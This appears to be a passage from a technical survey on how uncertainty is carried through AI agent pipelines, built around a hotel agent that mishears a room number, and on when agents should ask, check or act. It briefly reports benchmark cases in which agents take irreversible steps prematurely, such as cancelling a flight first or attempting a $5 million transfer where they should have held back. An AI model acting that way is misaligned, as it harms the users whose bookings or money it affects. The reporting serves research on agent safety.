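| Company earnings calls | 15.9% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| Air traffic control | 42.0% | 37.4% | 34.6% |
| Medical speech | 15.6% | 12.1% | 11.9% |
| Short read sentences | 17.9% | 12.4% | 9.2% |
| Conversations about films | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The list of names accounts for most of the improvement in every row. Extra transcripts made a clear difference on air traffic control and the short sentences, but almost none elsewhere. The method of combining them also mattered. On air traffic control, merging the five transcripts with a word-by-word vote raised the overall WER from 35.8% to 40.5% because it inserted extra words, while using GPT-4o to choose one lowered it to 33.7%.

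The hotel's agent needs to know which room this caller has reserved, because a list of valid rooms would include both 2 and 12. It should also make the correction before translation, because the resemblance that explains the mistake is lost in English. RECOVER rejects a replacement whose spelling is less than 50% similar to the original. By the usual formula, "dos" and "doce" are exactly 50% similar, but "two" and "twelve" are only 33% similar.

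*AVERT* (2026), a system that tracks what a speaker wants over a conversation, checks the audio for particular candidate values instead of transcribing everything again. For the hotel, that would mean testing the recording for "dos" and "doce". An ordinary program could then multiply the resulting scores by the probabilities from the booking records, so the choice of room would not depend on whether a language model used the scores.

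## How can an agent carry uncertainty from step to step?

Even if the hotel's recognizer passes on both of its readings, "dos" at 0.55 and "doce" at 0.45, the uncertainty can still be lost later. If the agent writes "guest wants to cancel room two" in its notes and relies on them for the next ten steps, it has no record that room twelve was almost as likely. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, use the term "confidence laundering" for cases like this, where an uncertain decision becomes a tidy intermediate result that later components trust more than the evidence warrants.

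Five methods published between 2024 and 2026 are designed to carry uncertainty from step to step. PropUQ-MAS, SAUP and UProp calculate scores that include uncertainty from earlier steps. AUQ keeps written doubts in the agent's memory, and LProp passes on the competing answers themselves.

### Adding inherited doubt to a step's own

The simplest arithmetic comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, who treat a run as a graph. Each output is a node, with an arrow to it from every earlier output that the agent used. The calculation for node $v$ has three inputs:

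- $u_v$, the chance that the agent makes a new mistake at this step, which a program estimates from token probabilities or the agent's stated confidence
- $r_p$, the total uncertainty already calculated for each earlier output $p$
- $\alpha_{pv}$, the chance that the agent accepts output $p$ if it is wrong

An output is right only if the agent makes no mistake of its own and accepts no wrong input. If these events are independent, the total uncertainty is

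$$r_v = 1 - (1 - u_v) \prod_{p} (1 - \alpha_{pv}\, r_p)$$

Suppose the recognizer in the hotel's chain passes on only "dos", but a program keeps the recognizer's score for it. The translator has a 1% chance of making its own mistake, and the agent has a 2% chance. Both accept whatever they receive, so $\alpha = 1$.

| Step | Own uncertainty | Calculation | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizer | 0.45 | No earlier step | 0.450 |
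| Translator | 0.01 | $1 - 0.99 \times (1 - 0.450)$ | 0.456 |
| Agent | 0.02 | $1 - 0.98 \times (1 - 0.456)$ | 0.466 |

The agent on its own would report 2% uncertainty about the cancellation, but the total uncertainty is 47%. When every step accepts its input, the formula reduces to the product rule ($0.55 \times 0.99 \times 0.98 \approx 0.53$).

If the agent also checked the guest's name and rejected half of all wrong requests, its $\alpha$ would be 0.5 and the total would fall to 24%. That figure is too optimistic, because the formula counts every rejected error as repaired. An agent that finds another guest's name on room two avoids one mistake but may still not know that the caller meant room twelve.

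The rule also increases uncertainty when agents agree, although their agreement should reduce it. If two agents independently reach the same answer and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, a third agent that accepts both would inherit 36% uncertainty ($1 - 0.8^2$).

In practice nobody knows $\alpha$, so PropUQ-MAS has each agent report how much it relied on each input. When an input was wrong, agents that reported the least reliance on it repeated the error 5% of the time, and those that reported the most repeated it 97% of the time. Even so, setting $\alpha$ to 1 everywhere lowered AUROC by only 0.003 to 0.044 in tests with Qwen3-8B, so most of the benefit evidently comes from including inherited uncertainty at all.

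Liu and colleagues tested the method on teams of four agents, using models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, that answered school mathematics and medical exam questions and wrote Python functions. On medical questions, with four Qwen3-8B agents in a chain, adding inherited doubt raised AUROC from 0.754 to 0.842 for token probabilities and from 0.600 to 0.791 for stated confidence. It added about 0.2 seconds per question. Some results got worse. For example, with Qwen3-14B on mathematics, AUROC for token probabilities fell from 0.715 to 0.677. These tests measure ranking, so they don't show whether an agent with a total of 0.47 is wrong 47% of the time.

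### Scoring a whole run

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the uncertainties of all the steps into one score, with more weight on steps where the agent seems to be losing its way. SAUP first calculates an uncertainty $U_i$ for each step from its token probabilities. It then calculates a weight $W_i$ from two distances in meaning: how far the agent's work has moved from the question, and how poorly its latest action fits the observation that came back. The simple version adds the distances. A learned version feeds them to a hidden Markov model, which infers whether the run is on course, somewhat off course or far off. For $N$ steps, the output is

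$$U_{\text{run}} = \sqrt{\frac{(W_1 U_1)^2 + (W_2 U_2)^2 + \cdots + (W_N U_N)^2}{N}}$$

Squaring makes one very doubtful step count for more than it would in a plain average. With step uncertainties of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 and equal weights of 1, the score is 0.36, and doubling the first weight raises it to 0.70. But if the agent takes seven more steps at 0.1, the equally weighted score falls from 0.36 to 0.21. That would mislead the hotel, because a misheard room number is just as likely to be wrong after those seven steps. The weights probably wouldn't correct this, because SAUP bases them on distance from the question as the agent received it.

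The experiments used Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o on three sets of questions, with Wikipedia or Google as a tool. The gains varied a lot. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, SAUP with learned weights reached an AUROC of 0.783 with Llama 3 70B. The same formula without weights scored 0.629, and the best method that looked only at the final step scored 0.610. On HotpotQA with GPT-4o, the formula scored 0.778 with learned weights and 0.782 without them. The learned weights also require example runs labelled by hand.

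Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate a step's own uncertainty from what it inherits. If $x$ is the task and $y_t$ is the decision at step $t$, then

$$H(y_t \mid x) = H(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x) + I(y_t\,;\,y_{1:t-1} \mid x)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the earlier decisions are known, and the second is the uncertainty that comes from the different decisions the agent might have made earlier. Suppose the hotel's agent first decides which room the caller means, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and then cancels that room. The cancellation is certain once the agent has chosen a room, so all 0.69 units of its entropy come from the choice of room.

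Calculating the inherited term exactly would require trying every possible history, so UProp estimates it by sampling. At each step until the task ends, it draws ten possible decisions and follows one at random. It runs the whole task this way ten times. The more the other nine decisions differ from the chosen one, the more uncertainty UProp passes to later steps. Its output is the average total uncertainty over the ten runs, adjusted for their length.

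UProp measures those differences by comparing text, so it treats "cancel room 2" and "cancel room 12" as almost identical. Like other sampling methods, it also gives no warning if every sample starts from the same faulty transcript.

Duan and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3. On Linux tasks, UProp's average AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best simpler method, which averages each step's entropy. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing the inherited part lowered AUROC on the Linux tasks by 0.04 to 0.07, depending on the model.

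Repeated sampling is slow. In the medical test with Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues measured 11.3 seconds per question for UProp, compared with 1.3 for PropUQ-MAS with token probabilities. Repeating real actions is a worse problem than the delay. A researcher can reset a Linux test machine and run the task ten times, but a hotel would need a simulated booking system to measure its agent's uncertainty without making ten real bookings.

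### Keeping the reasons in memory

A score at the end of a run can't stop a bad action in the middle. AUQ, the method of Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore acts on doubt at each step:

1. The agent proposes an action, states its confidence from 0 to 1 and explains its doubts.
2. If its confidence reaches a threshold (0.85 by default), it acts.
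3. If not, it makes three new attempts, with an instruction to address the doubts it described.
4. For each different action, AUQ adds up the confidence of the attempts that chose it and divides by three. The highest total wins.
5. If that total is still below the threshold and the agent has been working from only its last few steps, AUQ loads the full history and tries again.
6. The agent's memory keeps the action, confidence and explanation for later steps to use.

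Suppose the agent decides to ask the caller in two attempts, with confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and to cancel room two in a third, with confidence 0.95. Asking scores 0.50 and cancelling scores 0.32, so the agent asks, even though its most confident decision was to cancel.

The main test compared success rates on 140 ALFWorld household tasks and 140 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
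|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Doubts in memory, no reflection | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection, no doubts in memory | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both (AUQ) | 74.3% | 42.9% |
| Vote among six attempts at each step | 69.5% | 37.1% |

Most of the improvement came from reflection. The agent completed only two more ALFWorld tasks and six more WebShop tasks when it also kept its doubts in memory. Memory helped more with calibration. On ALFWorld, the calibration error of the agent's final confidence was 0.306 for the plain agent, 0.109 with doubts in memory, and 0.174 with both memory and reflection.

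Reflection may have partly undone that improvement, because it can make an agent more confident in a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that during reflection, confidence often rose more in failed runs than in successful ones. They report that AUQ corrected 14.3% of the plain agent's failures and turned 3.6% of its successes into failures. Those figures match the ALFWorld result only if they are shares of all 140 tasks, which would mean 20 failures corrected and 5 successes lost.

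AUQ can preserve the recognizer's uncertainty, but only if another component first passes it to the agent. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the delay from the extra attempts may be unacceptable in live conversation.

### Revising the alternatives

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) passes on a list of candidate answers instead of a score or a note. Each candidate comes with a weight and 64 numbers that summarize the model's hidden state for that answer. The receiving stage also gets the question and any new evidence, but not the text that the first stage worked from.

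When evidence arrives, LProp updates the weight of each candidate $i$:

$$w_i^{\text{new}} \propto \bigl[(1 - \alpha)\, w_i^{\text{old}} + \alpha\, p_i\bigr]\, e^{\rho_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives the candidate from the new evidence alone, and $\alpha$ controls how much that probability counts. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in PropUQ-MAS. A small trained network calculates the adjustment $\rho_i$ from the evidence and the candidate's hidden-state numbers. LProp then rescales the weights to add up to 1, outputs the candidate with the largest weight, and uses 1 minus that weight as the uncertainty.

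With $\alpha = 0$, the update has the same form as Bayes' rule. In the hotel example, the booking records favored room 12 over room 2 by 45 to 1. If the network set $\rho$ to $\ln 45 \approx 3.8$ for room 12 and 0 for room 2, the weights would change from 0.45 and 0.55 to 0.97 and 0.03, as in the earlier calculation. The Bayes calculation took its adjustments directly from the records, but the network has to learn suitable ones from examples.

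In one recorded case, the first stage assigned a probability of 92% to the wrong answer to a statistics question and 5% to the right one. The right answer's probability rose to 77% after a second attempt at the solution, and to 87% after a check of that attempt. LProp could recover because the first stage had included the right answer among its candidates, but it can't add a candidate that the first stage left out.

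Shi and colleagues compared LProp with the other methods by splitting the evidence for each question. For BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about short passages, the first stage received the first third of a passage and the second stage received the rest, one third at a time. The table gives their results with Qwen3-8B.

| | SAUP | UProp | AUQ | LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, BoolQ | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
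| AUROC, StrategyQA | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, mathematics (MMLU) | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| AUROC, HotpotQA | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Correct answers, BoolQ | 76.3% | 78.7% | 74.8% | 83.1% |
| Tokens per question, BoolQ | 1,633 | 4,489 | 4,733 | 578 |

LProp also had the highest AUROC and used the fewest tokens on all four sets with the other model, Mistral 7B. But the comparison favors LProp in some ways. Its networks were trained on labelled questions for each kind of task (4,096 for BoolQ), while UProp and AUQ use no such training. SAUP ran with its simple distance weights instead of the learned ones. The researchers also added a reflection step to SAUP and UProp, which don't revise answers themselves, so the table doesn't show those methods in their original form. The token counts don't include training.

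All of these are question-answering tests on small models, without audio, translation or real actions. They show that alternatives inherited from earlier steps can help a model correct an answer, but not that the method would work on a phone call.

### What should cross the handoff?

One of LProp's follow-up experiments varied what the first stage passed on, while keeping the questions and the model, Qwen3-8B, the same. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with a retrained version of LProp in the last row.

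| Handoff | BoolQ | StrategyQA | Mathematics | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage's answer, before new evidence | 70.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 47.9% |
| Probabilities only | 78.1% | 66.7% | 89.8% | 47.3% |
| Written summary of up to 128 tokens | 82.5% | 73.3% | 90.8% | 49.6% |
| Probabilities and hidden states | 84.0% | 75.2% | 91.4% | 51.4% |

Hidden states did best on every dataset, but the written summary was close behind on most. On BoolQ, the summary gained 11.6 points, compared with 13.1 for the full method. Almost any language model can use a written summary, while LProp needs access to the model's internals and has to be fitted again for each new model. A company that buys its recognizer, translator and agent from different vendors usually can't use hidden states.

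| Handoff | Information kept | Cost | Works between vendors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | How doubtful the output is, but not which part or what else it could be | Almost none | Yes, but 0.8 from one model may not mean the same as 0.8 from another |
| Written note | The doubtful detail and the reason, if the writer noticed them | More text to read at every later step | Yes |
| Alternatives with scores | The competing values and how likely each is | Small for a few values | Yes, if both sides agree on a format |
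| Hidden states | Some of what the model had worked out about each candidate | Little storage, but training for each model | Generally no |
| Link to the audio or image | Everything in the original recording or picture | Storage, privacy controls and time to process it again | Yes, if a later stage has a model or tool that can read it |

The hotel needs alternatives more than it needs a general note, because the recognizer's doubt concerns one word with two likely values. A link to the recording would cover cases where the right word isn't among the alternatives. The handoff could therefore include all of the following:

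```
request: cancel a booking
room:    2 (0.55), 12 (0.45)
heard:   "dos" (0.55), "doce" (0.45)
audio:   call recording, seconds 1.6 to 2.1
```

The Spanish words are there because their English translations don't resemble each other. The scores should come from the recognizer, since a language model working from the transcript would have to invent them. A later summary must also copy these fields unchanged, or the uncertainty will be lost at the next handoff.

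None of the five methods tests a link to original audio or images. The closest is AUQ's step of loading the full history. Zhang and colleagues credit that step with a gain of 17.9 points for GPT-5.1 when the agent could otherwise use only its last five steps. That history is still text, so in the hotel's case it would contain "Cancel room two" from the start. Kudryavtsev and colleagues' transcript experiment is better evidence for such a link, because Gemini damaged far fewer correct transcripts when it had the recording.

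### A controller that keeps the probabilities

Even with a good format, some component has to combine the evidence. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a separate controller should do this instead of the language models. The controller keeps a probability for each possible state of the task. In the hotel example, each state is a room the caller might want to cancel. The controller updates the probabilities after every message and chooses the next action by weighing expected benefits against drawbacks.

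The proposal doesn't require every component to report a probability distribution. Models and tools can remain black boxes if the controller has learned from past outcomes how reliable their messages are. Suppose the recognizer writes "dos" and gives no score, but past calls show that it writes "dos" for 95% of callers who say "dos" and for 5% of those who say "doce". With the same booking records as before, the controller would calculate

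$$P(\text{room 12} \mid \text{"dos", records}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 0.70$$

It would favor room 12 even though the only transcript it received names room 2.

The calculation depends on accurate error rates, and these may be much higher on a noisy line. The controller may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a second recognizer with the same error rates also writes "dos". If the controller treats the two as independent, the probability of room 12 falls from 70% to 11%, but it should stay at 70% if the second recognizer only repeats the first one's mistakes. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and their remedies include checking the controller's estimates against real outcomes, giving less weight to related evidence, and referring the case to a person when the probabilities are fragile.

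The main objection is that nobody has shown that agents need such a controller. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that ordinary prompting works well on short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that agents perform worse without explicit probabilities. They describe their own examples as starting points, not complete algorithms. None of the five methods above fully implements the idea either. LProp comes closest, since it updates a distribution as evidence arrives, but it doesn't weigh the consequences of different actions.

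A hotel cancellation suits a controller because there are few possible rooms and the records are exact. Building a controller for a caller who says "sort out my trip" would be much harder because nobody can list all the possible meanings in advance.

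## When should the pipeline stop, ask or check before acting?

Suppose the hotel's agent combines the recognizer's two readings with the booking records and calculates a 97.4% probability that the caller wants to cancel room 12. It can cancel the booking now or ask the caller first. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong cancellation would do compared with the inconvenience of a question.

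### A threshold for acting

Let $p$ be the probability that the action is right, $L$ the loss if it is wrong, and $c$ the cost of a question that settles the doubt, mostly the caller's time. An agent that acts at once has an expected loss of $(1-p)L$. An agent that asks loses $c$ and then acts correctly. Acting at once is therefore at least as good as asking when

$$(1-p)L \le c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p \ge 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

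If a wrong cancellation is 50 times as bad as asking a question, the agent should act only if it is more than 98% sure. It is 97.4% sure, so it should ask. If the hotel can easily undo a cancellation, so that a mistake is only 5 times as bad as asking, the threshold falls to 80% and the agent should act. Lin and colleagues trace this kind of rule to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer.

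The rule needs an accurate $p$. Agents often overstate their confidence. One that reports 99% but is right 85% of the time would act when its expected loss was 15. The hotel should calculate $p$ from recognizer scores, booking records and the outcomes of past calls instead of asking the agent how sure it is.

### Why the risk of failure is not enough

The threshold rule also assumes that a question can still prevent the loss. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of having the wrong room in each situation below, and a question again carries a penalty of 2.

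| Situation | Expected loss without asking | Expected loss with asking | Benefit of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet cancelled, and a mistake costs 100 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Not yet cancelled, but staff will catch and reverse half of all mistakes in time | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Not yet cancelled, and undoing a mistake costs 10 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Already cancelled, and another guest has taken the room | 10 | 12 | −2 |

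The chance of a mistake is the same in every row, but asking is worthwhile only in the first two. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, call the last column the intervention advantage. For an intervention $i$ after a history $h$, it is

$$A_i(h) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{intervene with } i,\, h] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue},\, h]$$

where $U$ is the value of the final outcome after subtracting all costs. An agent should intervene when the advantage is positive and, if it has several options, choose the one with the highest expected value.

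Zhang and colleagues measured how often risk and advantage diverge. They replayed small models' attempts at ALFWorld household tasks up to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting from there. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time. Moving the threshold could not separate the two kinds of case, because they were mixed together all along the risk scale. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the resulting decisions.

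When Zhang and colleagues trained the predictor on the value of intervening instead of on whether the agent would fail, the average loss relative to the best option fell from 0.513 to 0.094. They then tested a controller trained on intervention outcomes on 300 new tasks, where it could hand tasks over to GPT-5.4. It handed over 35% of tasks and the success rate was 45%, compared with 48% and 37% for a controller that used failure risk. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check and answer again.

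Interrupting an agent can also make it fail. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, let $p_f$ be the share of tasks that an agent fails without help, $r$ the share of those failures that an intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

$$p_f\, r - (1 - p_f)\, d$$

which is positive only if $p_f > d/(r+d)$. In a 50-task ALFWorld pilot with the small model Qwen3-8B, interventions rescued about 12% of failures and ruined about 56% of successes. They would therefore help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test a warning message raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

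The same method made a better agent, MiniMax-M2.1, much less successful. It succeeded on 64% of HotpotQA questions without interventions but only 35% to 39% with them. The model that triggered the interventions predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94 across all the agents, but the interventions only undid the last action or warned the agent that it would probably fail. Asking the caller a question is probably less disruptive, because the answer provides new information.

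### Matching the response to the doubt

A low confidence score doesn't show what is wrong, and the wrong remedy wastes time. Retranslating "Cancele la habitación dos" can't recover "doce" if the speech recognizer transcribed it as "dos", and asking the caller to repeat the request won't fix a translator that drops negations.

| Source of doubt | Response | At the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Two words fit the sound | Listen again | Test the recording for "dos" and "doce" |
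| The caller was inaudible or vague | Ask the speaker | Ask which room to cancel |
| A database holds the answer | Consult records | Look up which rooms this caller has reserved |
| The translation is doubtful | Retranslate | Send the Spanish transcript to a different translator |
| The agent lacks permission, or its questions keep failing | Hand over to a person | Give a Spanish-speaking clerk the recording and both candidates |
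| Nobody can settle the doubt, and a mistake would be costly | Abandon the task | Tell the caller that no booking has changed |

Lin and colleagues match doubts and responses in a similar way for agents in general. An ambiguous request calls for clarification, a missing fact for a search or a handover, and an early error that has already spread for replanning or undoing steps. They also describe a way to choose between questions, which is to ask the one whose answer is expected to remove the most uncertainty about what the user wants. If $\theta$ is the user's intent and $A_q$ is the answer to question $q$, the best question maximizes

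$$I(\theta\,;\,A_q \mid h) = H(\theta \mid h) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(\theta \mid h, q, A_q)\bigr]$$

Suppose rooms 2 and 12 are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 0.69 nats. If the agent asks "Did you say *dos* or *doce*?", the caller has to say one of the same two words over the same bad line. If the recognizer confuses them 20% of the time, the answer removes only 0.19 nats, and even less if the recognizer tends to repeat its first mistake. Asking the caller to type the room number on the phone's keypad removes nearly all the uncertainty, because the answer doesn't pass through the recognizer.

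A handover needs a similar comparison, because people make mistakes too. By the standard rule, the agent should hand over when its expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the loss from involving them. If a mistake counts as a loss of 100 and a transfer as a loss of 5, handing over to a clerk who would get the room wrong 0.5% of the time has an expected loss of 5.5. The agent's expected loss at 97.4% confidence is 2.6, so a handover would make sense only if a mistake carried a larger loss or the agent were less sure.

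### Confirming what the caller said

Designers of telephone dialogue systems dealt with this problem long before language models, and they commonly use two kinds of confirmation. With explicit confirmation, the system asks "Do you want to cancel room twelve?" and waits for an answer. With implicit confirmation, it puts the value into its next question, such as "To cancel room twelve, I need your email address. What is it?" This adds almost no time when the number is right. A caller who hears the wrong number can object, but some won't notice the mistake or won't interrupt.

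Suppose an explicit confirmation costs 2 and catches every error, while an implicit one costs 0.5 and catches 70%. With the agent 97.4% sure, the expected total costs are:

| Loss from a wrong cancellation | Act at once | Confirm implicitly | Confirm explicitly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 26.0 | 8.3 | 2.0 |

With these invented but plausible costs, each method is best in one row. Implicit confirmation works only if the agent waits for the caller's next reply before cancelling anything.

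The caller can also mishear a confirmation. If the agent's "room two" is translated as "la habitación dos", a caller who expects "doce" (twelve) may hear that instead on a poor line. Adding a detail that differs between the rooms, such as the floor or the dates of the stay, makes the mistake easier to notice.

Even a yes or no can be misheard, so researchers began to treat dialogue as planning under uncertainty. In the usual formulation, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the system never observes the caller's goal directly. Like the controller that Papamarkou and colleagues propose, it updates a probability for each possible goal after every reply and chooses the action with the best expected result over the rest of the call.

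Suppose the agent asks whether the caller means room 12, and the recognizer gets yes and no right 95% of the time. If it hears "yes", the probability of room 12 rises from 97.4% to 99.9%. If it hears "no", the probability falls only to

$$\frac{0.974 \times 0.05}{0.974 \times 0.05 + 0.026 \times 0.95} \approx 0.66$$

Room 12 is still more likely, because the evidence for it was so strong that the agent is more likely to have misheard a "yes" than to have the wrong room. The agent should ask again, preferably in a different way, rather than cancel room 12 or switch to room 2. A rule that treats every "no" as final would wrongly reject room 12. A POMDP takes far more computation as the number of possible goals and replies grows, so practical systems have to approximate it.

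### Where to put the checks

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends more checking when the stakes are higher, the action is harder to undo, or the agent has more freedom to choose tools and remember past sessions. Its examples of irreversible actions include transferring money, deleting data and sending messages. It also recommends checking before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single check catches every kind of failure.

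For the hotel, the most useful places are:

- Before translation, while a program can still compare "dos" with "doce" and match both with the caller's bookings.
- Just before the cancellation, when the agent knows exactly which booking it is about to change and can compare the guest's name with the caller's.
- After the cancellation, with a text message to the caller and a period in which the hotel keeps the room free.

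A second model that reviews only the agent's text has the same weakness as the agent's own checks, because a misheard "Cancel room two" still matches a tool call with room = 2. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem in agents that read screens, where a text-based check can produce confident reasoning from a misread image. They recommend separate confidence estimates for what the agent perceived and what it decided. A useful check has to compare the action with evidence that the error didn't affect, such as the audio, the booking records or the caller's answer.

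An agent should also do all its searches before its first irreversible step. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancel first and then find no suitable seat, so the user has neither flight. In one of the benchmark's tasks, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory.

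Even a well-placed warning may not stop an agent. In some *AgentAbstain* tasks, the reason to stop appeared only during the work. In 74% of the runs where agents failed to stop on these tasks, a tool had already returned that reason. A hotel would be safer if its booking software refused the cancellation when the names didn't match, instead of leaving the decision to the model.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) compares checks during a task with checks at the end. An agent's uncertainty midway through a task poorly predicted whether it would succeed. With both models and on all three benchmarks, checking after the agent had finished gave more accurate results than AUQ, which makes an agent reflect whenever its stated confidence is low. The two methods used a similar number of steps. An agent can't discard a cancellation as it can a wrong answer at the end of a task, so the closest equivalent would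 be to let the hotel's agent prepare everything up to the cancellation, then check the complete plan before executing it.

### Do agents stop when they should?

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured both the gaps that agents missed and the needless questions they asked. They took programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each. The agent could ask for help at any time, but it got an answer only if it asked about one of the gaps. The table shows the database results. An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

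| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it never asked about | Questions about no real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 86.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 77.3% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 40.8% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 38.8% | 45.7% |

The pass rate fell steeply partly because an agent had to fill every gap to pass. But the agents also missed many gaps and asked many needless questions, so telling them to ask more or less often would not fix both problems. Reinforcement learning that rewarded well-targeted questions helped a model with 32 billion parameters find more gaps, ask fewer needless questions and complete more tasks.

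*AgentAbstain* tests whether agents can tell when to act and when not to. Each of its 263 pairs has one task that the agent should complete and a nearly identical one that it should refuse or ask about. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete, but only 59.1% of those they should refuse or ask about.

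The models were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They held back correctly on 58.5% of tasks that involved changing records and 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. In one task where they should have held back, three models tried to transfer \$5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. The hardest category was conflicting evidence, where the average model got 28% of pairs right. The hotel example is likely to be hard for the same reason, since another guest's name on the booking for room two is conflicting evidence.

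Popular benchmarks may encourage guessing. In some tasks in BFCL, a test of tool use, one of the user's messages lacks information the agent needs. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the scoring program skips the agent's response to that message, so a sensible question gets no credit and a guess isn't penalized at that point. They paired 223 of these messages with complete versions of the same requests. GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, and its average of the two rates was the highest of seven models. It ranked sixth by the official score on the same tasks.

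When Liu and Han added a line telling GPT-5.4 not to ask questions, its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points in three categories, although its decisions about when to act did not measurably improve. When they added a line telling another model, Gemma 4 31B, to ask before guessing, its decisions improved by 4.5 points, but its official score fell in three of four categories. A company that chooses an agent by this score could therefore choose one that guesses instead of asking.

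In longer tasks, it matters when an agent receives missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks and then supplied it at different points. On a set of tool-use tasks, agents that never learned a missing detail about the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. This rose to 78% when they learned it a tenth of the way through, but only to 44% when they learned it halfway through. Missing information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway. Agents that received it 90% of the way through did worse than agents that never received it (25% compared with 33%).

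Some of these results come from small groups of tasks, and late information isn't always harmful. On programming tasks, a missing rule still helped when it arrived 90% of the way through. In a separate test of 300 sessions, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50%, which is much too late for a question about the goal.

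Newer agents still have trouble asking the right questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests computer-operating agents with simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification 23.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11.8% of the time, while no other model asked more than 5% of the time. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% were not about any requirement. The simulated users' answers sometimes contradicted the task, so the benchmark probably understates how much a good question can help.

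All these tests give the agent written requests, and a careful reader can notice when information is missing or contradictory. A faulty transcript such as "Cancel room two" can seem complete and consistent, so these results probably overstate how well an agent would do when it receives one.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction offers a way to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. It produces a set of answers instead of one, and the set includes the right answer at least a chosen share of the time, such as 95%. The usual method needs $n$ past calls for which the hotel knows the right room:

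1. For each past call, subtract the probability that the system gave to the right room from 1. A high result means the system was badly wrong.
2. Sort the results and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate. With 99 calls and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th.
3. On a new call, keep every room whose result is no higher than that cutoff.

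If the cutoff is 0.60, the set contains every room with a probability of at least 0.40. A call with "dos" at 0.55 and "doce" at 0.45 therefore puts both rooms in the set, and the agent asks. If the set contains only one room, the agent acts. Lin and colleagues describe a similar method for robots, KnowNo, in which the robot asks for help when too many plans remain plausible.

The guarantee holds even if the recognizer's scores are badly calibrated, but it is an average over all calls. Suppose only 20% of calls produce a set with one room, and all the errors fall among them. The sets still include the right room in 95% of calls, but a quarter of the actions the agent takes without asking are wrong.

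The guarantee also assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption is reasonable for separate calls if the phone lines, callers and software stay much the same. It usually isn't reasonable for the steps within one call, because each step depends on the agent's earlier actions. An agent that has cancelled the wrong room will encounter error messages and upset callers that may be rare in the calibration data.

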